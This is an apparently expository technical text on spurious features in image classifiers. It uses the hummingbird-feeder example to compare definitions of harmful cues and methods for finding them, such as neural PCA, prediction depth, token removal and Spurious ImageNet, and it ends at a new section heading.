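| Nothing yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| A feeder, with the rest of the picture covered | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| A blurred shape | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| A blurred shape and a feeder | 1,500 to 99 | 94% |
| A feeder and clearly no bird | 0.3 to 99 | 0.3% |

In this collection, the presence of a feeder justifies a confident "hummingbird" answer when the shape alone would leave doubt. That answer is not justified when the feeder is in plain view with no bird at it, because the bird's absence is stronger evidence against a hummingbird than the feeder is for one. A classifier that still answers "hummingbird" gives too much weight to the feeder or too little to the bird's absence.

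The right weight for a cue depends on the image collection, however. In ImageNet-1k's training photographs, hummingbird feeders appear only in the hummingbird class, so their likelihood ratio is infinite. Unless some photographs are mislabeled, none shows a feeder without a bird, so a classifier can't learn from them that the bird's absence matters. Based on those photographs alone, it is correct to answer "hummingbird" for every feeder. A cue can therefore be excellent evidence in the training data and still be harmful under the sufficiency standard.

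### When the setting changes

The main objection to treating context as evidence is that its value changes from place to place. A shop that sells feeders might show them in half of its photographs, whether or not there is a hummingbird. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability that a blurred shape next to a feeder is a hummingbird should be 34%, the same as without the feeder. A classifier with fixed weights would still give it 94%.

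*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every setting, and unstable if it varies. For hummingbirds, the bird's throat is roughly stable and the feeder is unstable. The paper argues that training a classifier to ignore unstable features wastes information, and that the classifier can instead relearn their weights in each new setting.

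Their method needs photographs from the new setting but no labels for them. First, a classifier that uses only stable features gives each photograph a rough label, which may be wrong. A second classifier then learns to predict these rough labels from the unstable feature. Finally, a formula corrects for the errors in the rough labels:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

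Here $Y=1$ means the photograph contains a hummingbird, $\hat{Y}$ is the rough label, and $X_U$ is the unstable feature. The rough label is right for a share $\epsilon_1$ of the photographs with hummingbirds and a share $\epsilon_0$ of those without. The method can estimate both shares without true labels if the stable classifier's probabilities are accurate.

For example, suppose the rough labels are right for 80% of photographs with hummingbirds and 90% of photographs without them. If 45% of the feeder photographs from a garden get the rough label "hummingbird", the corrected probability is $(0.45 + 0.9 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 - 1)$, or 50%. If only 10% of a shop's feeder photographs get that label, the corrected probability is zero, because the 10% error rate on photographs without hummingbirds accounts for all of those labels.

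The method combines the stable and unstable features by adding the log odds of a hummingbird given each set, then subtracting the log of the overall odds of a hummingbird, which it would otherwise count twice. This is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough photographs, the result approaches the best possible prediction. The proof requires that the stable features be informative in the new setting and that the stable and unstable features be independent given the label.

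They tested the method on ColorMNIST, where the task is to separate low handwritten digits from high ones and each digit is coloured red or green. The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, but its relationship to the label changes in the test data. An ordinary classifier was right 27.9% of the time and theirs 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a classifier that learned from labelled test images. The benefit was smaller on PACS, a more realistic set of pictures in four styles, where relearning the weights raised accuracy by two to three percentage points in each style. On a set of medical images, all the methods they compared did about equally well.

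This answers the objection well for a camera that stays in one garden and collects thousands of photographs. It helps less with a classifier that receives single photographs from anywhere, because that classifier has no batch from which to relearn how much weight to give the feeder. The method must also start with a reliable classifier that ignores feeders, which Eastwood and colleagues say is perhaps its greatest practical difficulty.

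The independence condition is also doubtful for feeders. A hummingbird is probably easier to photograph clearly at a feeder than in a tree, so feeders and clear views would tend to occur together. But the condition may not be necessary. It does not hold in one of Eastwood and colleagues' artificial datasets, and the method still reached 88.6% accuracy there, when the highest possible was 90%.

### Harm as ease of learning

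Murali and colleagues call a feature spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. They consider a spurious feature harmful if it is easier to learn during training than the core features, and benign if it is harder. This is because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. A network may therefore come to rely on a simple cue before it has learned the object.

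They also state the condition formally. Let $\Psi_M^{P}(X, y)$ be the difficulty, for a model $M$, of predicting the label $y$ from the image $X$ when the images come from a distribution $P$. A spurious feature $s$ is harmful for that model if and only if

$$\Psi_M^{P_{tr}}(X, y) < \Psi_M^{P_{tr}}(X, y \mid do(s))$$

where $P_{tr}$ is the training distribution. The term $do(s)$ means that someone has broken the link between the cue and the label, for instance by pasting feeders at random into photographs of every class. The cue is harmful if this makes the task harder.

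Taken literally, the formal condition makes many more cues harmful than the definition in words does. For example, a feeder might be harder to learn than a hummingbird but help the model classify a few blurred photographs. Breaking the feeder's link with the label would make those photographs harder to classify, so the feeder would be harmful by the formula and benign by the definition in words. Almost any cue that improves a model's predictions would be harmful in the formal sense, even if the model weights it exactly according to Bayes' rule.

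### Prediction depth

To measure difficulty, Murali and colleagues mainly use prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. It is the number of layers that a trained network needs before its answer to a particular image is settled. One computes it as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and store the output of every layer.
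2. Run the new image through the network. At each layer, find the 30 training images with the most similar outputs.
3. At each layer, take the most common label among those 30 images as that layer's vote.
4. Find the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. The number of that layer is the prediction depth.

If the votes in a six-layer network are "bee", "hummingbird", "bee" and then "hummingbird" for the last three layers, and the final answer is "hummingbird", the depth is 4. The match at layer 2 doesn't count because the vote changes back to "bee" at layer 3.

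Baldock and colleagues found that an image's depth was similar across repeated trainings and across related network designs. On average, networks learned images with low depth earlier in training and classified them correctly more often. Low depth is normally a good sign, but Murali and colleagues treat it as a warning when the task is hard, because a network that reaches a difficult diagnosis in its first few layers has probably found an easy cue.

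One of their examples is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which is hard to see on an X-ray. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, so many X-rays of patients with the condition also show a drain. In a network with 121 layers, the mean depth was 53 for a dataset in which every patient with the condition had a drain, and 75 for one in which none did. The network scored a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one with probability 0.94 if the patient with the condition had a drain, and 0.74 if not. It therefore did worse on patients who had not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

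### The Dominoes experiment

Murali and colleagues tested their definition on Dominoes, artificial images made of one small picture above another. The bottom picture is the core feature and the top picture is the cue. In one version, the bottom shows a coat or a dress from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, and the top shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST. Each digit always appears with the same garment, so either half is enough to identify the class. In another version, the top shows an aeroplane or a car from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The researchers trained a ResNet18 network four times on each version, then blanked the top half to see what the network had learned about the bottom.

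| Bottom picture (mean depth) | Top picture (mean depth) | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with top blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
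| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Japanese character with a white patch (1.1) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

Guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy, so the networks that had the digit as a cue could barely use the clothes. Those that had the aeroplane or car relied almost entirely on the clothes. Before the blanking, the accuracies were nearly the same, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

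The white patch is an exception. It is easier than the digit below it, so the definition predicts an accuracy near 50%, but the average was 68.78%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across the four runs. Murali and colleagues explain that the two depths, 1.1 and 2.2, are close together, so the network's random starting weights can determine which feature it learns. Their rule is therefore reliable only when one feature is clearly easier than the other.

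The experiment measures a different kind of harm from the one Neuhaus and colleagues define. Blanking the top half tests whether a network needs the cue. Testing whether the cue is sufficient would require blanking the bottom half instead, which Murali and colleagues don't report doing.

They also trained a network on real photographs in which 90% of the cows were on grass and 90% of the birds on water. It was 97.2% accurate in training, but 59.9% accurate on photographs with the pairing reversed. A network trained on equal numbers of each combination was 80.2% accurate on the reversed photographs. A cow on water lacks the usual cow background and has the usual bird background, so these errors also involve both a missing cue and a misleading one.

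### One cue, two architectures

Whether a cue is easy depends on the network as well as the images. In another example from Murali and colleagues, the task is to separate even digits from odd ones. Every even digit in the training data has a white patch in the bottom left corner, and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. In the test data, the patch's position is random.

A multilayer perceptron, a simple network that treats each pixel position separately, learns to use the patch's position and does badly on the test. A network called Deep Sets cuts the image into pieces, processes each piece separately and combines the results without regard to the pieces' positions. It can't distinguish a left patch from a right one, so it can't use the patch to classify the image. The cue is therefore harmful for the perceptron but benign for Deep Sets, even though both have the same training data.

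The sufficiency standard also depends on the classifier, so it could lead to the same two verdicts. Only the evidence standard depends on the photographs alone, and in this example the patch is perfect evidence during training but no evidence in the test.

### Later work on ease of learning

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the connection between simple cues and harm, but adds further conditions. One is how often the cue agrees with the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified network with one part for the spurious feature and another for the core feature. It proves that the network at first learns the spurious feature faster if

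$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. If it always agrees ($\alpha = 1$), the stronger feature comes first. If it agrees 75% of the time, it has to be more than twice as strong as the core feature. At 50% it can never come first.

The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of using a particular model is

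$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$, $N$ is the number of training images, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. Say that a model based on a simple cue costs 100 bits plus 0.30 per image, while one based on the object costs 1,000 bits plus 0.05 per image. The cue is cheaper up to 3,600 images, and the object is cheaper after that. More data would thus cure the reliance on a simple cue.

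More data can instead make networks rely on a spurious feature. Marty and colleagues trained networks on digits with a watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did but was complicated to learn. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the shape, and with more data they switched to the watermark. Across their experiments, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions.

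This result contradicts the rule that a cue is benign if it is harder to learn than the object. The rule held in Dominoes because the clothes already predicted the label perfectly, so learning a harder cue could not help a network predict it better. When the core feature is less reliable, as with blurred or partly hidden birds, learning a harder cue can help. The experiments used artificial cues, though, and Marty and colleagues caution that real networks may mix several partly useful features instead of switching between them.

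The training method can also change the outcome. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard rule for updating a network's weights, with Muon, a newer rule that learns different features at a more even pace, on images of digits with an added spurious pixel. Stochastic gradient descent favours the dominant feature, so it did better when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright. For regression models, which predict numbers, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, also has an influence.

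### Three verdicts on the feeder

The bird feeder is harmful under the sufficiency standard for the ImageNet classifiers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested. The evidence standard gives a different result because it is based on what a well-calibrated observer could infer from the feeder, which is good evidence of a bird in a garden, though not in a shop. The classifiers are right to count the feeder as evidence, but they give it so much weight that they can predict a bird when there is none.

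It is unclear whether feeders are harmful under Murali and colleagues' standard, because neither team measured whether they are easier to learn than hummingbirds. If feeders are easier, they are harmful, as they are under the sufficiency standard. If they are harder, they are benign by the definition in words, even though classifiers mistake empty feeders for hummingbirds. Feeders could be harder to learn and still cause this mistake, because a classifier can learn the feeder in addition to the bird.

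How easily a model learns a cue mainly predicts whether the model will use it instead of the object. A model could do this in Dominoes, where every training image had the cue, but it can't use feeders instead of hummingbirds, because most of the hummingbird training photographs don't contain a feeder.

The formal condition leads to yet another answer. Suppose the mean prediction depth of hummingbird photographs would be 30 without feeders, and a feeder lowers it to 10 in the 15% of photographs where it is plainly visible. The mean for the class falls by 3, so the feeder is harmful by the formula. But hummingbirds are one of a thousand classes, so the mean for the whole training set falls by only about 0.003. Someone who monitored only that mean would miss the feeder, even if the classifier labelled every empty feeder "hummingbird".

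## Finding candidate features inside a classifier

An average over a whole training set can hide a cue that appears in only some photographs of one class, so a search for such cues has to examine each class separately. Neuhaus and colleagues do this with class-wise neural PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. They apply it to the classifier's internal features for each class's training photographs to find groups within the class, such as hummingbird photographs with a feeder.

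### Neural PCA step by step

The method starts at the penultimate layer, where a ResNet50 has reduced the photograph $x$ to 2,048 internal features, $\phi(x)$. The first step multiplies each feature by its weight for class $k$:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Each entry of $\psi_k(x)$ is the amount that one neuron adds to the class's logit. Without the weights, the search would also pick up variation that doesn't affect this logit. For example, the activation of a neuron that responds to blue skies may vary a lot between hummingbird photographs, but if the neuron's weight for "hummingbird" is zero, it can't affect the hummingbird logit.

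The second step averages these lists over the class's training photographs and subtracts the average, $\bar\psi_k$, from each one. The third computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)^T$$

where $I_k$ is the set of training photographs of class $k$. An entry of this matrix is large when two neurons' contributions tend to rise and fall together. The matrix's eigenvectors, $v_1, v_2, \dots$, are directions at right angles to each other. The first is the direction in which the photographs differ most, the second is the direction in which they differ most at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the neural PCA components.

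The last step converts each component into logit points:

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = d_l(x) \sum_j v_{l,j}, \qquad d_l(x) = v_l^T\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

Here $d_l(x)$ measures how far the photograph lies from the class average in direction $v_l$. The sum of the entries of $v_l$ gives the number of logit points per unit of that distance. The logit is then

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \sum_j \bar\psi_{k,j} + b_k$$

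The last two terms are the same for every image and add up to the average logit of the class's training photographs. A photograph's "hummingbird" logit is therefore this average plus the contribution of each component, which can be negative.

In an invented example, a class has three neurons and ten training photographs. All ten show a hummingbird, which adds 6 points through the first neuron. Two also show a feeder, whose bottle adds 3 points through the second neuron and whose red feeding ports add 4 through the third. The bias is zero.

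| Photograph | Bird | Bottle | Ports | Feeder component $\alpha$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and feeder (2 of 10) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5.6 | 13 |
| Bird only (8 of 10) | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | 6 |
| Class average | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Feeder only (not in training) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5.6 | 7 |

The training photographs differ in only one direction, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which combines the bottle and the ports into a single feeder component. The bird is in every photograph, so it becomes part of the average. A cue that was equally visible in every photograph would also become part of the average, and neural PCA would not find it. Real cues vary in size and clarity, which leaves some variation to detect, but the method is best suited to cues that appear in only some of a class's photographs.

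The feeder component adds 5.6 points to the "hummingbird" logit for a photograph of an empty feeder, just as it does when there is a bird. Without the bird, the logit is 6 points lower, at 7. Whether the classifier still predicts "hummingbird" depends on the logits of the other classes, so a large $\alpha$ shows that the classifier uses the feeder but not that the feeder is harmful.

### A picture of one component

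A component is a list of 2,048 numbers, so a person still has to work out what it stands for. The training photographs with the highest $\alpha$ help with this. Neuhaus and colleagues also generate a picture for each component:

$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \operatorname*{argmax}_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ \alpha_l^{(k)}(g + \delta)$$

Here $g$ is a uniform grey image and $\delta$ is a change to it. A program takes 200 steps to search for the $\delta$ that raises $\alpha$ the most, while keeping the overall size of $\delta$ below $\epsilon = 30$. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this limit allows each colour value to change by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neuhaus and colleagues keep the limit small to avoid the exaggerated pictures that earlier methods produced. They use an adversarially robust classifier because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise.

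The program is designed to raise only $\alpha$, one part of the logit, rather than the probability of the class. If the resulting picture shows a feeder without a bird and the classifier still confidently predicts "hummingbird", the feeder was enough to produce that prediction, at least in this picture. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore treat high confidence on a picture that shows mainly the cue as a strong sign of a harmful feature. If the confidence is low, they conclude that the classifier may have learned the cue but that the cue does not trigger the class by itself.

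This sign can mislead in both directions. A grey background contains little that could raise the score of a rival class, so a cue may give its class the highest score there but not in a photograph of a garden. A cue that fails to do this within the budget might still succeed in a photograph that shows it large and sharp. The hummingbird picture also contains features of red flowers, so we can't tell from it whether the feeder or the flowers matter more.

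### Screening a thousand classes

ImageNet's thousand classes have 2,048 components each, or about two million in total, which is far too many to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues keep the 128 components with the most variance in each class, since the variance and the $\alpha$ values fall off quickly after the first few. They then generate a picture for each of these components and keep the ten whose pictures the classifier assigns to the class with the highest confidence.

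A person then looks at each component's picture and at the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha$. Heatmaps made with GradCAM, a common explanation method, mark the regions that contribute most to $\alpha$. The person marks the component as spurious if it meets three conditions:

1. The generated picture mainly shows something that does not belong to the class.
2. The five photographs consistently show the same thing.
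3. The heatmaps lie mostly outside the class object.

A machine learning researcher spent about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and marked 337 components. A second person checked these and removed any the two disagreed on, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

The second check removes false alarms but can't recover anything the first reviewer overlooked while spending an average of 4.5 seconds on each component. The search also misses a cue if ten components that show the class object itself have pictures the classifier is more confident about. The classifier may therefore have more harmful features than the screening found. Some of the 322 features it did find may be harmless in real photographs, so Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs for 100 of them in a dataset called Spurious ImageNet.

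### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi had already searched part of ImageNet by examining single neurons of a robust ResNet50. They ranked the neurons by their average contribution to the class:

$$IV_{k,j} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j$$

Here $\bar\phi_j$ is the average output of neuron $j$ over the training photographs that the classifier assigns to class $k$. They kept the five highest-ranked neurons for each class.

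Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each neuron. They saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the photographs in which a program had amplified whatever the neuron responds to. The amplified versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. One heatmap, for example, covered both a cougar and some wires, and the amplified photograph showed that the neuron responds to the wires. The workers decided whether the neuron's feature was part of the main object, a separate object or background. If most of them chose separate object or background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class.

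Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes, which they chose largely for their unusually high or low accuracy, and found 160 spurious features in 93 of them. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them.

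The 630 features are nearly twice as many as the 322 that Neuhaus and colleagues found, but the two searches counted different things. Singla and colleagues were looking for any spurious feature, so a neuron could qualify because its heatmaps lay outside the object. They also made their amplified pictures from photographs that already contained the feature and often the object. Such pictures can show what a neuron responds to, but not whether the feature alone would produce the class prediction. The 630 features therefore include benign ones. The searches also used different robust classifiers and inspected different numbers of candidates, so the totals are weak evidence of which method is more sensitive.

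Another drawback of single neurons is that one neuron can serve several classes. Singla and colleagues show a neuron that probably responds to mountains. It is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for classes such as "valley" and "volcano". A ResNet50 has only about two neurons per ImageNet class, so some sharing is unavoidable. A neural PCA component belongs to one class and can combine many neurons, so it can separate a feature that no single neuron represents cleanly.

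### Why the search missed the feeder

The original search and its extension both missed the bird feeder for "hummingbird", the graffiti for "freight car" and the plants for "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues show that these cues also affect the robust classifier that Singla and Feizi had examined, so a search of it could have found them. When they applied neural PCA to that classifier, the top five components for "hummingbird" showed distinct groups of photographs, while the top five neurons showed groups that resembled one another and included no feeder.

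The ranking by average contribution explains much of this. In the invented class above, the bottle and ports together add 7 points to a photograph with a feeder, more than the bird adds. But only two photographs in ten have a feeder, so the two neurons contribute 0.6 and 0.8 points on average. If six neurons shared the bird's 6 points equally, each would contribute 1 point on average, and the top five would all show the bird. Neural PCA subtracts the average first, so the feeder becomes the most prominent component.

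Singla and Feizi's own results also point to this weakness. They found at least 19 spurious features at each of the five ranks, with more at the fourth and fifth. They suggested that a thorough analysis might have to inspect more than five neurons per class.

### Adding noise to the cue

To measure how much classifiers depend on the features they had found, Singla and Feizi added random noise to one region of a photograph at a time:

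$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The mask $m$ is close to 1 where the feature's neuron is active and close to 0 elsewhere, $z$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. They preferred noise to a black box because a classifier has not trained on photographs with black regions, and that unfamiliarity alone might change its answer. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a person can still see what is in the noisy region.

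An ordinary ResNet50 correctly classified 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Averaged over all the classes tested, though, noise in spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise in core regions for all four ordinary networks in the comparison.

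The drake result is good evidence that the network needs the water to recognise the duck. It does not show that water alone is enough for the network to predict "drake", because every test photograph contained a drake.

Adding noise to the core regions comes closer to testing whether the cue is sufficient, since it damages the object and leaves the cue intact. But at $\sigma = 0.25$ the duck's head is still recognisable, so a drop of 4.6 points may mean only that the network can still detect the object despite the noise. Stronger noise would hide the head, but the masks are approximate and may not cover the whole object. Neuhaus and colleagues make the same objection more generally, noting that the noise test leaves it unclear whether any of these features triggers a class by itself.

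When Singla and colleagues applied the noise test to 42 pretrained models, they found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. A cue that seems decisive in a robust classifier may therefore have less influence on an ordinary one, so researchers have to check each candidate on the classifier they intend to use.

### Heatmaps and unsuspected cues

A simpler way to look for cues is to take an ordinary classifier and use an explanation method to show which parts of a photograph led to the prediction. If the heatmap highlights a watermark, the user has found a cue that nobody suspected. In practice, this approach is not always dependable. Adebayo and colleagues published two studies on using such methods to find spurious features, in 2020 and 2022, and Neuhaus and colleagues describe the outcome as "mixed success".

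A heatmap can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which some methods produced plausible heatmaps for networks with random weights. Even an accurate heatmap only marks a place, so the user still has to guess which property of that place matters, as with the cougar and the wires. A cue without a location, such as a person's gender, may not show up at all.

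### Removing tokens

Kang and colleagues remove parts of the image and measure what happens, instead of using heatmap methods. They study vision transformers, networks that cut a photograph into square patches and process each as a separate unit, or token. Their version uses 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. Unlike a ResNet, it can process a photograph with some tokens missing, so the gaps don't have to be filled with grey or black. Filling gaps can cause errors. In their examples, a ResNet50 labelled a partly masked panda "soccer ball" and a partly masked corgi "doormat", while vision transformers with the same tokens removed got both right.

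The method removes one token at a time and records how much the probability of the correct class falls. It then compares the tokens inside a box that people have drawn around the object with those outside it. The maximum token spuriosity index is

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest fall from a token outside the box}}{\text{largest fall from a token inside the box}}$$

If the most influential token on a feeder lowers the probability of "hummingbird" by 15 points and the most influential token on the bird lowers it by 10, the index is 1.5. Kang and colleagues treat values above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. A second index uses averages instead of maxima.

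The method was applied to three vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, using 38,775 ImageNet validation photographs and excluding those in which the object filled nearly the whole frame. On the photographs that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for a network trained conventionally on labels and 0.35 for one trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. Training thus seems to affect how much a network uses parts of the image outside the object, even when it classifies the image correctly.

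Most of the classes with the highest values had very small objects. For the ordinarily trained network, "space bar" averaged 4.99, "puck" 3.84 and "ping-pong ball" 3.35. The result for "space bar" agrees with Singla and Feizi's finding that all five of its top neurons were spurious. But a high index doesn't always indicate a fault in the classifier. In some "rapeseed" photographs, the box surrounds a few plants in a field full of them, so the other plants count as outside the object. The method uncovered some cues a user might not have thought of, including watermarks.

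Kang and colleagues also conclude that misclassified photographs involve more spurious features, but their figures support this only in part. The mean M-TSI of the ordinarily trained network rose from 0.64 on the photographs that all three networks classified correctly to 0.94 on those that at least one got wrong. But the increase came from photographs with small objects. For objects that covered more than 80 tokens, the index was lower in the second group. The index based on averages was also slightly lower in the second group, at 0.51 compared with 0.54. The method tracks the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't show what produced the wrong answer on a misclassified photograph.

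Nobody has checked these indices against a list of known spurious features, and such lists rarely exist for large datasets. Kang and colleagues compared the indices with a version of the noise test on 4,375 photographs from 20 classes. The two methods agreed for 59.5% to 79.5% of the photographs on whether there was a spurious correlation, depending on the network and the index. This agreement is modest, since two unrelated yes-or-no tests that lean the same way would agree at least half the time. Agreement with GradCAM was far weaker. For the ordinarily trained network, an M-TSI computed from GradCAM heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original M-TSI on correctly classified photographs.

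Token removal, like the noise test, finds cues that a classifier uses when the object is present, but it can't distinguish harmful cues from benign ones. It may also underestimate the effect of large cues. If a feeder covers 30 tokens, removing one leaves 29, and the probability of "hummingbird" may hardly change. A better test of harm would remove every token that shows the bird and check whether the network still predicts "hummingbird". Even then, the pattern of missing tokens might reveal the bird's outline.

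### Descriptions from users

People can also look for a classifier's cues by studying its mistakes. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that shows a user the correctly classified photographs of one class beside the misclassified ones. The user looks for a difference and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". The program then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to sort the photographs by the user's description. It reports how well the description separates the errors from the correct answers, and the user can try again with other words.

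In a study, 26 non-experts needed an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird, many participants named the background, with words such as "forest" or "water". In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they also found that the classifier tended to misjudge people with "dirty blonde" or bleached hair, which researchers had not known.

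Lee and colleagues then retrained the classifiers to do equally well with and without the described feature. When they used each participant's best description, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background averaged 69.8%, compared with 63.4% after ordinary training, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%.

The researchers themselves used the program on ImageNet and found 31 groups of photographs that a classifier handled badly. It recognised sliding doors in buildings, for example, but missed all of those on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, and this time overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Several of the groups, such as black minivans and pink velvet, do not involve a spurious feature in the sense used here, because they are unusual examples of the object itself.

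Clarify can reveal some harmful features but not others, because users see only photographs that contain the class object. If a user notices that the misclassified "fountain" photographs tend to show water jets, and the classifier labelled them "fireboat", the user has found a harmful spurious shared feature. Similarly, in Waterbirds, a land bird misclassified as a "waterbird" on a water background shows that the background can determine the prediction. But a user looking at hummingbirds would never see an empty feeder, so they would not notice the spurious class extension.

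### Searching with generated pictures

The methods above need either the classifier's internal features or a collection of labelled photographs. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues using only the probabilities that a classifier returns, as someone would have to do with a commercial service. An image generator draws a picture from a short text, and the classifier scores the picture for a chosen class. One language model then suggests changes to the text based on the score and whether it is rising, and another rewrites the text.

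The search begins with "a picture of a random object" and stops when the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the chosen class, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so one class can take more than four hours.

The program also splits the most successful texts into single words, has the generator draw each word by itself, and keeps the five words whose pictures score highest. For "dog sled", these might include "huskies" and "snow". This step comes close to testing for sufficiency. If the classifier labels a picture of nothing but snow as "dog sled", then snow is a harmful feature, at least for generated pictures.

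A word's place on the final list doesn't prove that the feature it names can make the classifier predict the class without the class object. In the ImageNet experiments, a text counted as successful if the classifier gave its picture a probability of just 1% for the class, and the program keeps the best five words even if none of them makes the classifier predict the class. The generator may also add things that the text doesn't mention. It might draw a hummingbird when asked only for a feeder, because it too has learned from photographs in which the two occur together. Someone has to look at each picture and confirm that the class object is missing.

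Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes by comparing the five words with the class name. UNBOX scored 0.64 for a ResNet50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, while random words scored 0.03. These scores show that the search finds relevant words without access to the network's weights. They are a poor measure of how well it finds cues, because a cue such as "feeder" is further from the class name than "hummingbird" is.

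The procedure for Waterbirds was different and further from a test of sufficiency. The search began with "a picture of a bird", and an image-captioning model listed the contents of the high-scoring pictures. The lists included "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds, which matches the known bias of the dataset. But most of these pictures presumably contained a bird, so the words may only describe where the generator usually draws one. Testing whether water alone would produce the waterbird prediction requires pictures of water without birds.

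## Testing with photographs that show the cue but not the object

A photograph of an empty bird feeder tests directly whether a feeder alone can make a classifier predict "hummingbird". ImageNet's test set has few such photographs, because every image in the hummingbird class should show a hummingbird and images in other classes rarely show its feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore took the photographs for Spurious ImageNet, which covers one spurious feature for each of 100 classes, from outside ImageNet. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, point out that held-out images rarely include such counter-examples unless the dataset was built for this purpose.

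### Building Spurious ImageNet

The photographs come from OpenImages, a public collection of about 9 million images. Neuhaus and colleagues used four classifiers to choose them: the robust ResNet50 in which they had found the cues, and three ordinary networks called ResNeXt101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B. For each class, they did the following:

1. Keep the photographs that at least two of the four classifiers assign to the class.
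2. Sort them by $\alpha$, the number of points that the cue's neural PCA component adds to the class's logit.
3. Have two people label the top-ranked photographs. The label "in" means that the photograph contains features of the class, "out" that it contains only the spurious feature, and "trash" that it contains no class features but is too unlike the spurious feature to be useful.
4. Select 75 photographs that both people labelled "out".

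The dataset has 7,500 photographs. The labelling rule excludes images that show the class object or any class features, so a feeder with a hummingbird printed on the bottle should not count as cue-only.

For the examples printed in their paper, Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter rule that required all four classifiers to predict the class. They checked the 625 top-ranked photographs that the robust classifier assigned to each class. Between 77 (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car") photographs per class met this rule without showing the object. Because OpenImages has so few photographs of hummingbird feeders, they also searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for phrases such as "hummingbird feeder".

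### Photographs instead of masks and noise

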